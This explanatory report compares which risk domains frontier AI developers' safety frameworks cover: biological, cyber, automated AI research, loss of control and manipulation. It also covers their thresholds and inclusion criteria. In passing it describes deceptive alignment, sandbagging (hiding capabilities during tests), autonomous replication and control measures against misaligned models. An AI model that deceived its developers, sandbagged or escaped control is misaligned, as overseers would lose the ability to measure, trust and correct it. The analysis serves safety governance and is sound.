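# Which risk domains frontier AI developers include in their scaling commitments, and why they change

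## What does it mean for a scaling commitment to cover a risk?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, called safety frameworks, on the severe harms those models could cause. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

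The core of most frameworks is a set of conditional promises called scaling commitments, where "scaling" means making models more capable. The developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections will be in place before it releases the model or develops it further. To do this, the developer needs a capability threshold, which describes the ability that would be too dangerous to leave unguarded, and evaluations, which test whether a model has reached the threshold or is getting close. It also has to specify which safeguards are required at the threshold, and somebody has to review the test results and decide.

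Developers write scaling commitments separately for each risk domain, a class of harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model can improve quickly at one dangerous skill and hardly at all at another, and a single danger score would hide that difference.

### Where the if-then form came from

The idea originated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023. Anthropic (2023) was the first company to adopt it, with a policy that took effect on 19 September 2023. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals for the approach and compared its scheme with the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps its most notable commitment was to pause scaling or delay a release whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to follow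 the matching safety procedures.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general proposal a week after Anthropic published its policy. It used biological weapons as an example. Suppose a language model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail. Its developer would need to be confident that no user could get that help from the model, and that nobody could steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy. If the developer weren't confident that it could prevent misuse by users, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it weren't confident that it could prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

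METR hoped that conditional commitments would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found the danger. That argument depends on accurate tests, and METR conceded that the science of testing was very new. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

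OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its framework. The company would grade each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), persuasion, and model autonomy. It promised to release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and to keep developing only those that scored high or lower.

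Google DeepMind published its version on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies how a model could cause severe harm and determines the minimum ability it would need to play a part in that harm. "Early warning evaluations" are meant to detect when a model is approaching a threshold. The initial domains were autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The promised response was looser than OpenAI's. If a model triggered a warning, Google DeepMind would apply a mitigation plan that weighed benefits against risks, whereas OpenAI's commitment flatly barred release.

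Four days later, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which made the form close to an industry norm. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai.

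METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists every framework published by December 2025, twelve in all. Ten belong to the sixteen original Seoul signatories, so six signatories were still missing from the list many months after the deadline. Not all twelve frameworks follow the full if-then form. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. A company can therefore have a safety framework without having made a scaling commitment in the strict sense.

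### Four degrees of coverage

A framework's coverage of a risk is usually a matter of degree. A company may attach binding safeguards to a risk, promise to study it, leave it to the terms of service, or not mention it at all. The table lists these degrees, with examples from 2025.

| Degree of coverage | What the developer promises | What it owes the public | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal domain | To test models against a threshold, and to hold back a model that crosses it until the safeguards are ready | Test results, the reasoning behind a release and, above the threshold, an account of the safeguards | Biological and chemical weapons at OpenAI |
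| Domain under study | To work on threat models and better tests | Summaries of findings, where feasible | Nuclear and radiological weapons at OpenAI |
| Usage rules and monitoring only | To forbid the misuse and look for people who attempt it | The rules themselves | Persuasion at OpenAI |
| Not mentioned | Nothing | Nothing | Automated AI research at Meta |

OpenAI calls its formal domains Tracked Categories and its domains under study Research Categories. For each major release, it commits to publishing the scope and results of its testing in the Tracked Categories, though it may redact or summarise them. Most of this appears in a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes alongside a model. Outsiders can read the card and judge whether OpenAI kept this commitment.

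A Research Category carries a weaker commitment. OpenAI promises to develop the threat model and ways to measure the risk, but a release does not normally depend on the results. The distinction is not always sharp. "Long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, is only a Research Category. To address this risk, OpenAI still plans to require a report on safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, but only once the model reaches High in any Tracked Category.

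Usage rules constrain a model's users, who can break them, rather than the model itself. OpenAI bars people from using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and it investigates influence operations. But it has set no level of persuasive ability at which it would have to withhold a model.

Omission is the hardest degree of coverage to interpret. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks but has no entry for automated AI research. An omission like that could mean that the company thinks the risk is remote, deals with it elsewhere, or hasn't worked out what to write. OpenAI said in 2023 that its own list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a process to look for categories it had missed.

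### A worked example: biological and chemical weapons at OpenAI

Since April 2025, OpenAI has used two capability levels in every Tracked Category. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent". A High model must have strong security during development and adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model must have safeguards against the harm itself during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

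A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. The help has to go beyond what novices could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so a model that merely repeats a textbook does not qualify.

A model can reach Critical in two ways. It might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the class that US health authorities reserve for pathogens with high mortality and easy transmission. Or it might, if connected to laboratory equipment, complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human involvement. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had not yet specified sufficient safeguards for Critical, and it committed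 to halt further development until it had.

A framework's scope depends on these definitions as much as on its list of domains. In the 2023 version, a model also counted as high if it enabled an expert to develop *any* novel threat, on the reasoning that even a weak one would be an early sign of later catastrophic ones. The 2025 thresholds don't cover weak novel threats developed by experts, so the domain is still in the framework but part of what it covered is not.

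OpenAI tests for these levels in two stages. It first runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every covered model. Each evaluation has a score, fixed in advance, that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Slower "deep dives" then check the automated results through expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out the dangerous behaviour), laboratory studies and outside assessors. The company aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker might get past the refusals, and it treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

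The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company, which judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group only makes recommendations; the chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and may do so without the group's participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

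OpenAI first put these procedures to serious use in the summer of 2025. Until then, it had argued that its models were not capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. In June, OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web, runs code and carries out multi-step tasks for a user, and treated it as High in the biological and chemical category.

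The evidence in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is mixed. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT Agent scored no higher than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human baseline of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored highest among the models but below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests, and judged that it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience. They also found mistakes in its advice that could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

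OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could enable a novice to make a weapon, but it acted as if the model had crossed the High threshold. It reasoned that earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and that a series of gains that each looked minor could put a model over the threshold without any single test showing it. Press accounts tended to miss the distinction between treating the model as High and showing that it had the capability. Fortune (2025), for example, said the classification meant that the model can give novices meaningful assistance, which is more than OpenAI had claimed.

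As safeguards, OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weaponisation and to withhold actionable detail on research that could be used for either medicine or attack. A fast classifier screened all traffic for biology and passed what it found to a reasoning model, which decided whether the user could see the answer. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous content, but roughly a third of what it flagged was flagged wrongly. OpenAI accepted these false alarms in order to catch more dangerous content. Human reviewers could also ban accounts, and OpenAI offered a bounty to researchers who found ways past the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group found these measures sufficient, and OpenAI released the product.

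In the same card, OpenAI judged ChatGPT agent below High in cybersecurity, so that domain triggered no special safeguards. OpenAI also applied the High label in biology to gpt-5-thinking, again as a precaution, and later treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

### What lies outside the promise

If biology had not been a Tracked Category, OpenAI's framework would not have required any of these safeguards before ChatGPT agent launched. OpenAI might well have added some of them anyway, but if it hadn't, outsiders could not have pointed to a broken commitment.

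OpenAI's 2023 framework covered persuasion. A model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" would have scored high, and OpenAI had promised not to release such a model until safeguards brought the score down to medium. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It could now release the same model without publishing any measure of its persuasiveness and without breaking any scaling commitment, although OpenAI's usage rules and the law would still apply.

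However, adding domains to the list does not necessarily improve safety. A formal domain needs a test that catches the danger early without constant false alarms, and METR doubted from the start that anyone could be sure of building such tests. OpenAI makes measurability one of its criteria for a Tracked Category. Without a good test, outsiders have little basis for holding a company to its threshold.

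The signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to set thresholds for "severe risks", but the text does not list the domains a framework must include, so each company draws up its own list. The signatories also promised to publish an update with their reasons if they later change their approach.

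## Which risk domains does each developer cover today?

Almost every developer with a published safety framework covers biological weapons and cyberattacks. About half set a threshold for automated AI research, and about half set one for autonomy or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Nuclear and radiological weapons get less attention. Only Google DeepMind, and apparently Microsoft, set a threshold for harmful manipulation, which means using a model to systematically change people's beliefs or behaviour in ways that cause serious harm.

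The table below starts from the twelve developers that METR listed in December 2025 and reflects newer versions of their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the company's first framework in the first half of 2026.

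OpenAI still uses its April 2025 framework. Under that framework, it designated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. Astra is the first OpenAI model at that level. The row may soon be out of date, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

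The xAI row describes the August 2025 version of the company's framework (xAI, 2025), which it has since revised twice. The marks for Amazon, Magic, G42, NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere follow METR's December 2025 summaries.

The marks show the four degrees of coverage described earlier, except that "under study" here includes any risk a developer names without setting a threshold.

| Developer | Version | Chemical and biological | Nuclear and radiological | Cyber | Automated AI research | Autonomy or loss of control | Manipulation |
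|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Formal | Formal | Formal | Formal | Formal | Formal |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Formal | Formal | Formal | Formal (under autonomy) | Formal | Formal (probably) |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Formal | Usage rules | Usage rules | Formal | Formal | Usage rules |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Formal | Under study | Formal | Formal | Under study | Usage rules |
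| Meta | 2, first half of 2026 | Formal | Not mentioned | Formal | Not mentioned | Formal | Not mentioned |
| xAI | August 2025 | Formal | Formal | Formal | Not mentioned | Formal | Not mentioned |
| Amazon | As of December 2025 | Formal | Formal | Formal | Formal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Magic | As of December 2025 | Formal (biological only) | Not mentioned | Formal | Formal | Formal | Not mentioned |
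| G42 | As of December 2025 | Formal (biological only) | Not mentioned | Formal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| NVIDIA | As of December 2025 | Under study | Under study | Under study | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Under study |
| Naver | As of December 2025 | Under study | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Under study | Not mentioned |
| Cohere | As of December 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Under study | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

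No Chinese developer appears in the table. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded them in July. Z.ai had promised to publish one when it signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, attributed the three companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation. It also urged Mistral, the leading European developer, to publish a full framework.

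### Where the frameworks agree and where they part

All nine developers that set capability thresholds have one for biological weapons, and all but Anthropic have one for cyberattacks. Anthropic has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons (one for known weapons, one for novel ones), one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. Its previous policy did cover cyber operations, according to METR. The current policy leaves concerns outside its scope to Anthropic's usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The lack of a cyberattack threshold is surprising because the Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's Mythos model as having found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

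Most of the widely shared domains concern outsiders misusing the model. Automated AI research and loss of control also concern what a model might do inside the company that built it, and each is a formal domain for only six of the twelve developers. The two groups overlap only partly. Amazon has a threshold for automated AI research but not for loss of control, while Meta and xAI have one for loss of control but not for automated AI research.

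Company size doesn't explain very well which domains a developer covers. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, covers automated AI research and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help). NVIDIA and Naver, both far larger, set no capability thresholds. Magic's product may be a better explanation, since a model that writes software well is already close to doing AI research.

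Four developers (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI) include nuclear and radiological risks as formal domains within CBRN. Meta, Magic and G42 started with narrower categories and never added nuclear risks.

Google DeepMind has the widest scope, with a formal mark in every column, but its use of "Tracked" is easy to confuse with OpenAI's. OpenAI's Tracked Categories are the domains with the fullest coverage, while Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels are thresholds below the Critical Capability Levels described earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) added these lower levels in an April 2026 update to its announcement of version 3.0, to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner". So far it has set them for CBRN and for machine learning research and misalignment. A model that reaches one must go through a proportionate version of the same risk review.

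### The scope of the other frameworks

Meta's first framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Meta worked backwards from catastrophic outcomes to the threat scenarios that could produce them, then asked how much a model would help someone carry out each scenario. One outcome was the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In one scenario for that outcome, a small cell could consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. Another outcome involved a well-resourced group using a model to develop a new biological agent faster. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

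The second version keeps those two domains and adds loss of control. Meta said the update also strengthened how it makes deployment decisions and introduced Safety & Preparedness Reports, its equivalent of a system card. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers all three domains. Before mitigations, Meta could not rule out that the model had reached the "high risk" threshold in both the chemical and biological domain and cybersecurity. It rated loss of control risk "moderate or lower". Meta then added safeguards, judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower" in all three domains, and released the model.

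Meta still does not list automated AI research as a risk domain. It may cover part of that risk under loss of control, but the omission is odd in a document that opens with the aim of bringing "personal superintelligence to everyone".

Microsoft grades each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical. In the version that METR compared, a model was rated medium for CBRN if it gave an expert (someone with PhD-level education) some assistance in developing a known threat. It was rated high if it gave meaningful help to an expert developing a novel threat, or to someone with a general science or engineering education developing a known one. It was rated critical if it helped an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowered the barriers to a low-skilled person producing a known one. Microsoft favored qualitative descriptions like these, arguing that they leave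 flexibility while risk assessment is still immature.

That version covered three domains: CBRN, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, which included AI research. The February 2026 version adds a separate threshold for loss of control and a fifth that appears to be for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance framework separate from its voluntary one, sets risk tiers for four domains: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. With the additions, Microsoft's framework covers all four.

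xAI, which develops the Grok models, uses two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control. It puts CBRN and cyber weapons under malicious use. Both categories were already in the first draft, which xAI (2025) issued in February and intended only for future models that were not yet in development. The company planned to replace the draft within three months; the version that METR compared came six months later. In December, xAI (2025) retitled the document the Frontier AI Framework and wrote it to comply with California's law on transparency in frontier AI. It kept the two categories and stated that they include catastrophic risk as that law defines it.

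xAI's latest revision, dated 30 June (xAI, 2026), follows the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. xAI now also commits to keep checking whether emerging risk domains are significant and severe enough to include. The June text may therefore cover more than the table's xAI row, which describes an older version.

xAI's wording has been tentative throughout. The February draft outlined thresholds that "could be used" to manage risk, and the August version outlined thresholds that xAI "may utilize". Neither phrase commits the company to using them, so the formal marks in its row are generous.

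Amazon covers CBRN weapons proliferation, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Under its framework, the development team will apply appropriate safeguards when evaluations show that a model has crossed a threshold in one of these domains. METR found conditions under which Amazon would halt deployment but none under which it would halt development. The framework has no domain for a model acting on its own against its developer's wishes, although developers worry about this in automated AI research, among other settings.

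NVIDIA, the chip maker, names an unusually wide range of risks. Besides cyber offence and CBRN, its list includes persuasion and manipulation, and unlawful discrimination at scale, which the large model developers leave out of their frameworks. NVIDIA assigns a model to a risk category according to the model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy, so it treats autonomy as a factor that worsens other risks rather than as a separate domain. METR found conditions for halting development in the framework but no capability thresholds, so the marks in NVIDIA's row are all "under study" or "not mentioned".

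The remaining four frameworks are narrower or less settled:

- **Magic** described "at least four" threat models: cyberoffence, automated AI research, autonomous replication and, with a "potentially" in front of it, biological weapons. It called its capability levels illustrative and committed to developing detailed evaluations before it deployed frontier coding models.
- **G42**, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, monitors biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. It is unusual in singling out biological design tools, specialised AI systems for biology, as something it needs new safety measures for.
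- **Naver**, a South Korean internet company, names loss of control and misuse, with biochemical weapons as its example of misuse. It sets no capability thresholds.
- **Cohere**, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, is furthest from the others. It deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These are harms that a business customer could run into with current models, and only malware overlaps with the table's columns.

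### How outside reviewers judge coverage

METR's comparison is a close reading of published policies. METR looked for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, recorded which policies contained each, and quoted the relevant passages. It then listed the threat models that each policy covers. It named biological weapons, cyberoffence and automated AI research as the most common, and autonomous replication, advanced persuasion and deceptive alignment as risks that only some developers evaluate. (Deceptive alignment means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals while it pursues others in secret.)

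In METR's list, eleven of the twelve policies cover biological weapons in some form, and eleven cover cyber threats if Cohere's malware provisions count. Only six cover automated AI research, so the case for grouping it with the other two, as METR's summary does, is much weaker. Five cover autonomy, misalignment or loss of control under various names.

The table differs from METR's list partly because some developers have since changed their policies. Anthropic no longer has thresholds for cyber operations or nuclear weapons, and Meta and Microsoft have added loss of control. METR also counts a threat model as covered whether or not it has a threshold, so NVIDIA's mention of manipulation looks the same as Google DeepMind's formal domain. For OpenAI, METR listed only the three Tracked Categories. A reader would conclude that OpenAI does nothing about nuclear weapons or long-range autonomy,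 but it is studying both.

The Future of Life Institute's index rates how well companies manage risk overall, not just which domains they cover. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. One area is safety frameworks, which covers how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. The choice of domains is only part of this area, and the experts could weight the evidence as they saw fit, so outsiders can't work out how much that choice affected the grade.

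Only five companies appear in both the index and the table, and their safety framework grades do not track how many domains they cover. Anthropic has formal domains in three of the six columns and received the highest grade, a B-. OpenAI and Meta also have three, but received a C+ and a C-. Google DeepMind has all six and received a C, and xAI has four and received a D. If the experts are roughly right, the number of domains in a framework affects its quality much less than how firmly the company binds itself in the domains it has.

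The index and the table differ most on xAI. The institute found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about deployment, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". By that standard, xAI has no formal domains. But METR had recorded both capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment in xAI's August 2025 framework. Both findings can be true if the framework contains these provisions but doesn't oblige anyone to act on them.

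xAI is also a problem for one of the institute's recommendations. The institute wants companies to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and METR noted that xAI relied on quantitative benchmarks more heavily than most other developers. Precise numbers have earned xAI little credit so far, because a number has no effect on a release unless the company has tied a decision to it.

More generally, the institute concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth". It criticised them for lacking quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. The table can't show this kind of change, because a domain can keep its threshold while the promise attached to it gets weaker.

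### Why the same mark can mean different things

The thresholds behind the nearly uniform chemical and biological column differ in whom the model would have to help and with what. G42's threshold concerns helping someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon. Magic's concerns helping a non-expert synthesise a viable pandemic agent, or an expert synthesise a novel threat. Anthropic has one threshold for people with basic technical training and another for well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. A model crosses the second if it can substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, and if the resulting weapon could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

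Developers also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 used a baseline without generative AI. An earlier baseline makes a threshold easier to reach, because help that older models could already give counts toward it.

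The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary, sometimes within one framework. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans specific protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security controls. For misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, it plans to report on the models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. The more demanding measures are in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. The table marks both domains as formal, although the commitment in the second is close to a promise of transparency.

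Google DeepMind partly considers what other companies have released when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards, it may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. For misalignment, a model that reaches the lower level can pass without further measures against misbehaviour if Google DeepMind judges it very unlikely to have the relevant harmful tendencies.

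A formal mark is probably least informative in the loss of control column, because developers differ so much over what counts as a safeguard. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, criticises xAI for relying on training its models to be honest and to have values "conducive to controllability". The post argues that a developer should add more protection even if it believes a model is reliably aligned. Its examples are Google DeepMind's work on control (measures that limit the damage a misaligned model could do) and Anthropic's alignment audits. The post also points out that xAI did not mention internal deployment, where a company's own staff use a model.

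The boundaries between columns are also somewhat arbitrary. Microsoft treats AI research as part of autonomy. Anthropic's threshold for automated research extends in principle to energy, robotics and weapons development, but its tests cover only AI research for now. Anthropic and OpenAI put some of their legal duties in separate compliance frameworks, so their rows look narrower than they would if each published a single document, as xAI does.

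Finally, two developers with identical thresholds could differ a good deal in how likely they are to notice a dangerous model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, criticizes the framework for including very little about evaluations and calls those in OpenAI's system cards "a mixed bag".

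## How do developers decide which risks belong?

OpenAI and Meta have each published criteria that a risk must meet to enter their frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe their scope more loosely and leave more to judgement. The criteria explain a good deal about which risks are included, but they don't settle every case, because most of them can be read strictly or generously.

### The published criteria

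In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring a risk to meet five criteria before becoming a Tracked Category. OpenAI said it drew partly on Meta's framework (Meta, 2025), which had set out four similar criteria two months earlier. The table compares OpenAI's criteria with Meta's current ones, from April 2026.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | It is possible to identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables severe harm | The same for catastrophic harm, plus at least one scenario along the pathway that Meta can simulate |
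| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for harm | No separate criterion |
| Severe (Meta: "catastrophic") | A plausible threat model leads to severe harm | The effects would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, existing tools (for example, those of 2021) could not produce the outcome at that scale, for that actor or at that cost | Nearly the same, but with no date |
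| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Nearly the same |

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It deliberately set this threshold high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with lesser harms through its other safety work. The threshold is also high by other standards. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google, puts large-scale economic damage at tens of billions of dollars. The report also cites the UK's National Risk Register, which calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

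Neither Meta's criteria nor the definition of "catastrophic risk" in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, contains figures. Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves legal definitions to its compliance frameworks.

OpenAI applies the criteria itself. It draws on internal research and, where appropriate, on academics, industry bodies, the US government and legal requirements, but outsiders have no vote under the framework. The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat model for each Tracked Category and considers whether new evidence on a Research Category justifies changing the framework.

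The two lists differ mainly on measurability, and the difference is small in practice. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes Tracked Categories as established areas with mature evaluations. Meta has no such criterion, but it leaves several possible catastrophes out of its framework because the methods for evaluating them are too immature. One of these is "physical autonomy", in which a model controls machines such as drone swarms or power grids.

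### Looser ways to set the scope

Anthropic's policy covers the catastrophic risks that the company prioritises most, but Anthropic doesn't publish a test for deciding which risks qualify. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that states how it chose which threats to assess. Outsiders can therefore examine its reasons after it has made a choice, but they can't use the policy to work out which risk it should add next.

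In version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025), Google DeepMind chose domains where "early research" suggested that severe risks from future models were most likely, and it promised to keep looking for others. It could therefore include harmful manipulation while admitting that research on the subject was at an early stage. It also expected harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and took that as a reason for lighter security, whereas OpenAI's criteria can exclude slow-developing risks altogether.

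The Frontier Model Forum lists four features of a risk that make a framework especially valuable: heightened marginal risk (the model adds danger beyond what existing tools allow), severity, credibility, and "velocity and irreversibility". These are close to Meta's four criteria, but the forum does not present them as conditions that every risk must meet.

### Six risks put through OpenAI's criteria

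OpenAI explains each decision in a few sentences and doesn't score risks against each criterion. Only the last column of the table below reports OpenAI's own decisions. The marks in the other columns come from applying its criteria independently, and several are debatable.

| Risk | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | OpenAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
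| Biological weapons | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for novices | Yes, on a generous reading | Tracked Category |
| Nuclear weapons | Doubtful | Not without classified information | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Research Category |
| Autonomous replication | Partly | Partly | Possibly | Yes | Probably | Research Category |
| Political persuasion | Possibly | Partly | Possibly | Partly | Doubtful | Does not fit the criteria |
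| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Possibly | Mostly after release | Doubtful | Partly | No | No separate verdict; studied outside the framework |
| AI-assisted seizure of power | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for a small group | Yes | Not listed |

Biological weapons come closest to meeting all five criteria. The causal pathway is easy to describe, and OpenAI estimates that millions of people could die if the ability to make the most dangerous class of agents spread. Tests only approximate how much a model helps, as the ChatGPT agent case showed. The last criterion is also harder to meet than it looks. An epidemic takes weeks or months to spread, and quarantine and vaccines can limit it, so the harm is neither instantaneous nor entirely irremediable. Biological weapons meet the criterion if "irremediable" also covers harms that society has few good ways to stop, which seems a reasonable reading.

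A nuclear attack would be sudden and severe, but OpenAI keeps nuclear weapons in a Research Category. This is mainly because no one can fully study their development outside a classified setting and because an attacker would still need fissile material.

OpenAI says it hasn't made autonomous replication a Tracked Category because the threat models aren't mature enough. Its definition is also hard to satisfy, because it counts only severe harm that a self-copying model causes without using abilities from the Tracked Categories. That excludes the most obvious routes, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The exclusion avoids double counting but leaves a rather abstract threat. Autonomous replication does better on the last criterion, since people would struggle to remove copies from computers they hadn't identified. OpenAI's planned response is to convert the domain into a Tracked Category.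 If it waits for a model to show the ability, it will be writing the thresholds and safeguards at about the time it needs them.

OpenAI said that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria, but did not say which ones they fail. The most likely are severity and the last criterion. Researchers can measure whether a conversation changes somebody's opinion, but changed opinions would lead to thousands of deaths through elections, governments or crowds, and no test of a model can capture all of that.

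Emotional dependence would probably fail the last criterion. It develops over repeated use, so tests before release would miss much of it, but the company could notice the pattern and change the product. The harm might still count as severe, because OpenAI's definition doesn't require a single event, and a product with enough users could in principle gravely injure thousands of people one at a time.

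The criteria are hardest to apply to the seizure of power. Someone who wants to take over a country today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that could do their work and always obeyed would remove that obstacle. A coup by a handful of people with almost no human help would count as "net new", even though coups are old, because that criterion depends partly on who can bring about the outcome. An entrenched regime might also be impossible to remove. The risk seems to meet four criteria but fails on measurability, because the danger depends on who controls the systems and how institutions respond, as well as on what a model can do.

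### Does a risk have to be measurable?

The case for measurability is that a company can't hold back a model for crossing a threshold if nobody can tell whether it has. Google DeepMind's early treatment of misalignment had this problem. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind described levels of reasoning at which a model might undermine human control, but it called these levels illustrative and gave no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Although the framework included misalignment, Google DeepMind was not obliged to do anything if a model reached one of the levels.

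However, this criterion excludes the risks that people understand least, which aren't necessarily the smallest. One example is sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than in real use, for instance by hiding what it can do. If a model did this well, OpenAI could underestimate its capabilities in all three Tracked Categories. Yet sandbagging is only a Research Category, where OpenAI puts capabilities that it can't yet measure rigorously or that cause harm only by weakening other safeguards. OpenAI plans to use testing methods that overcome sandbagging, or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability.

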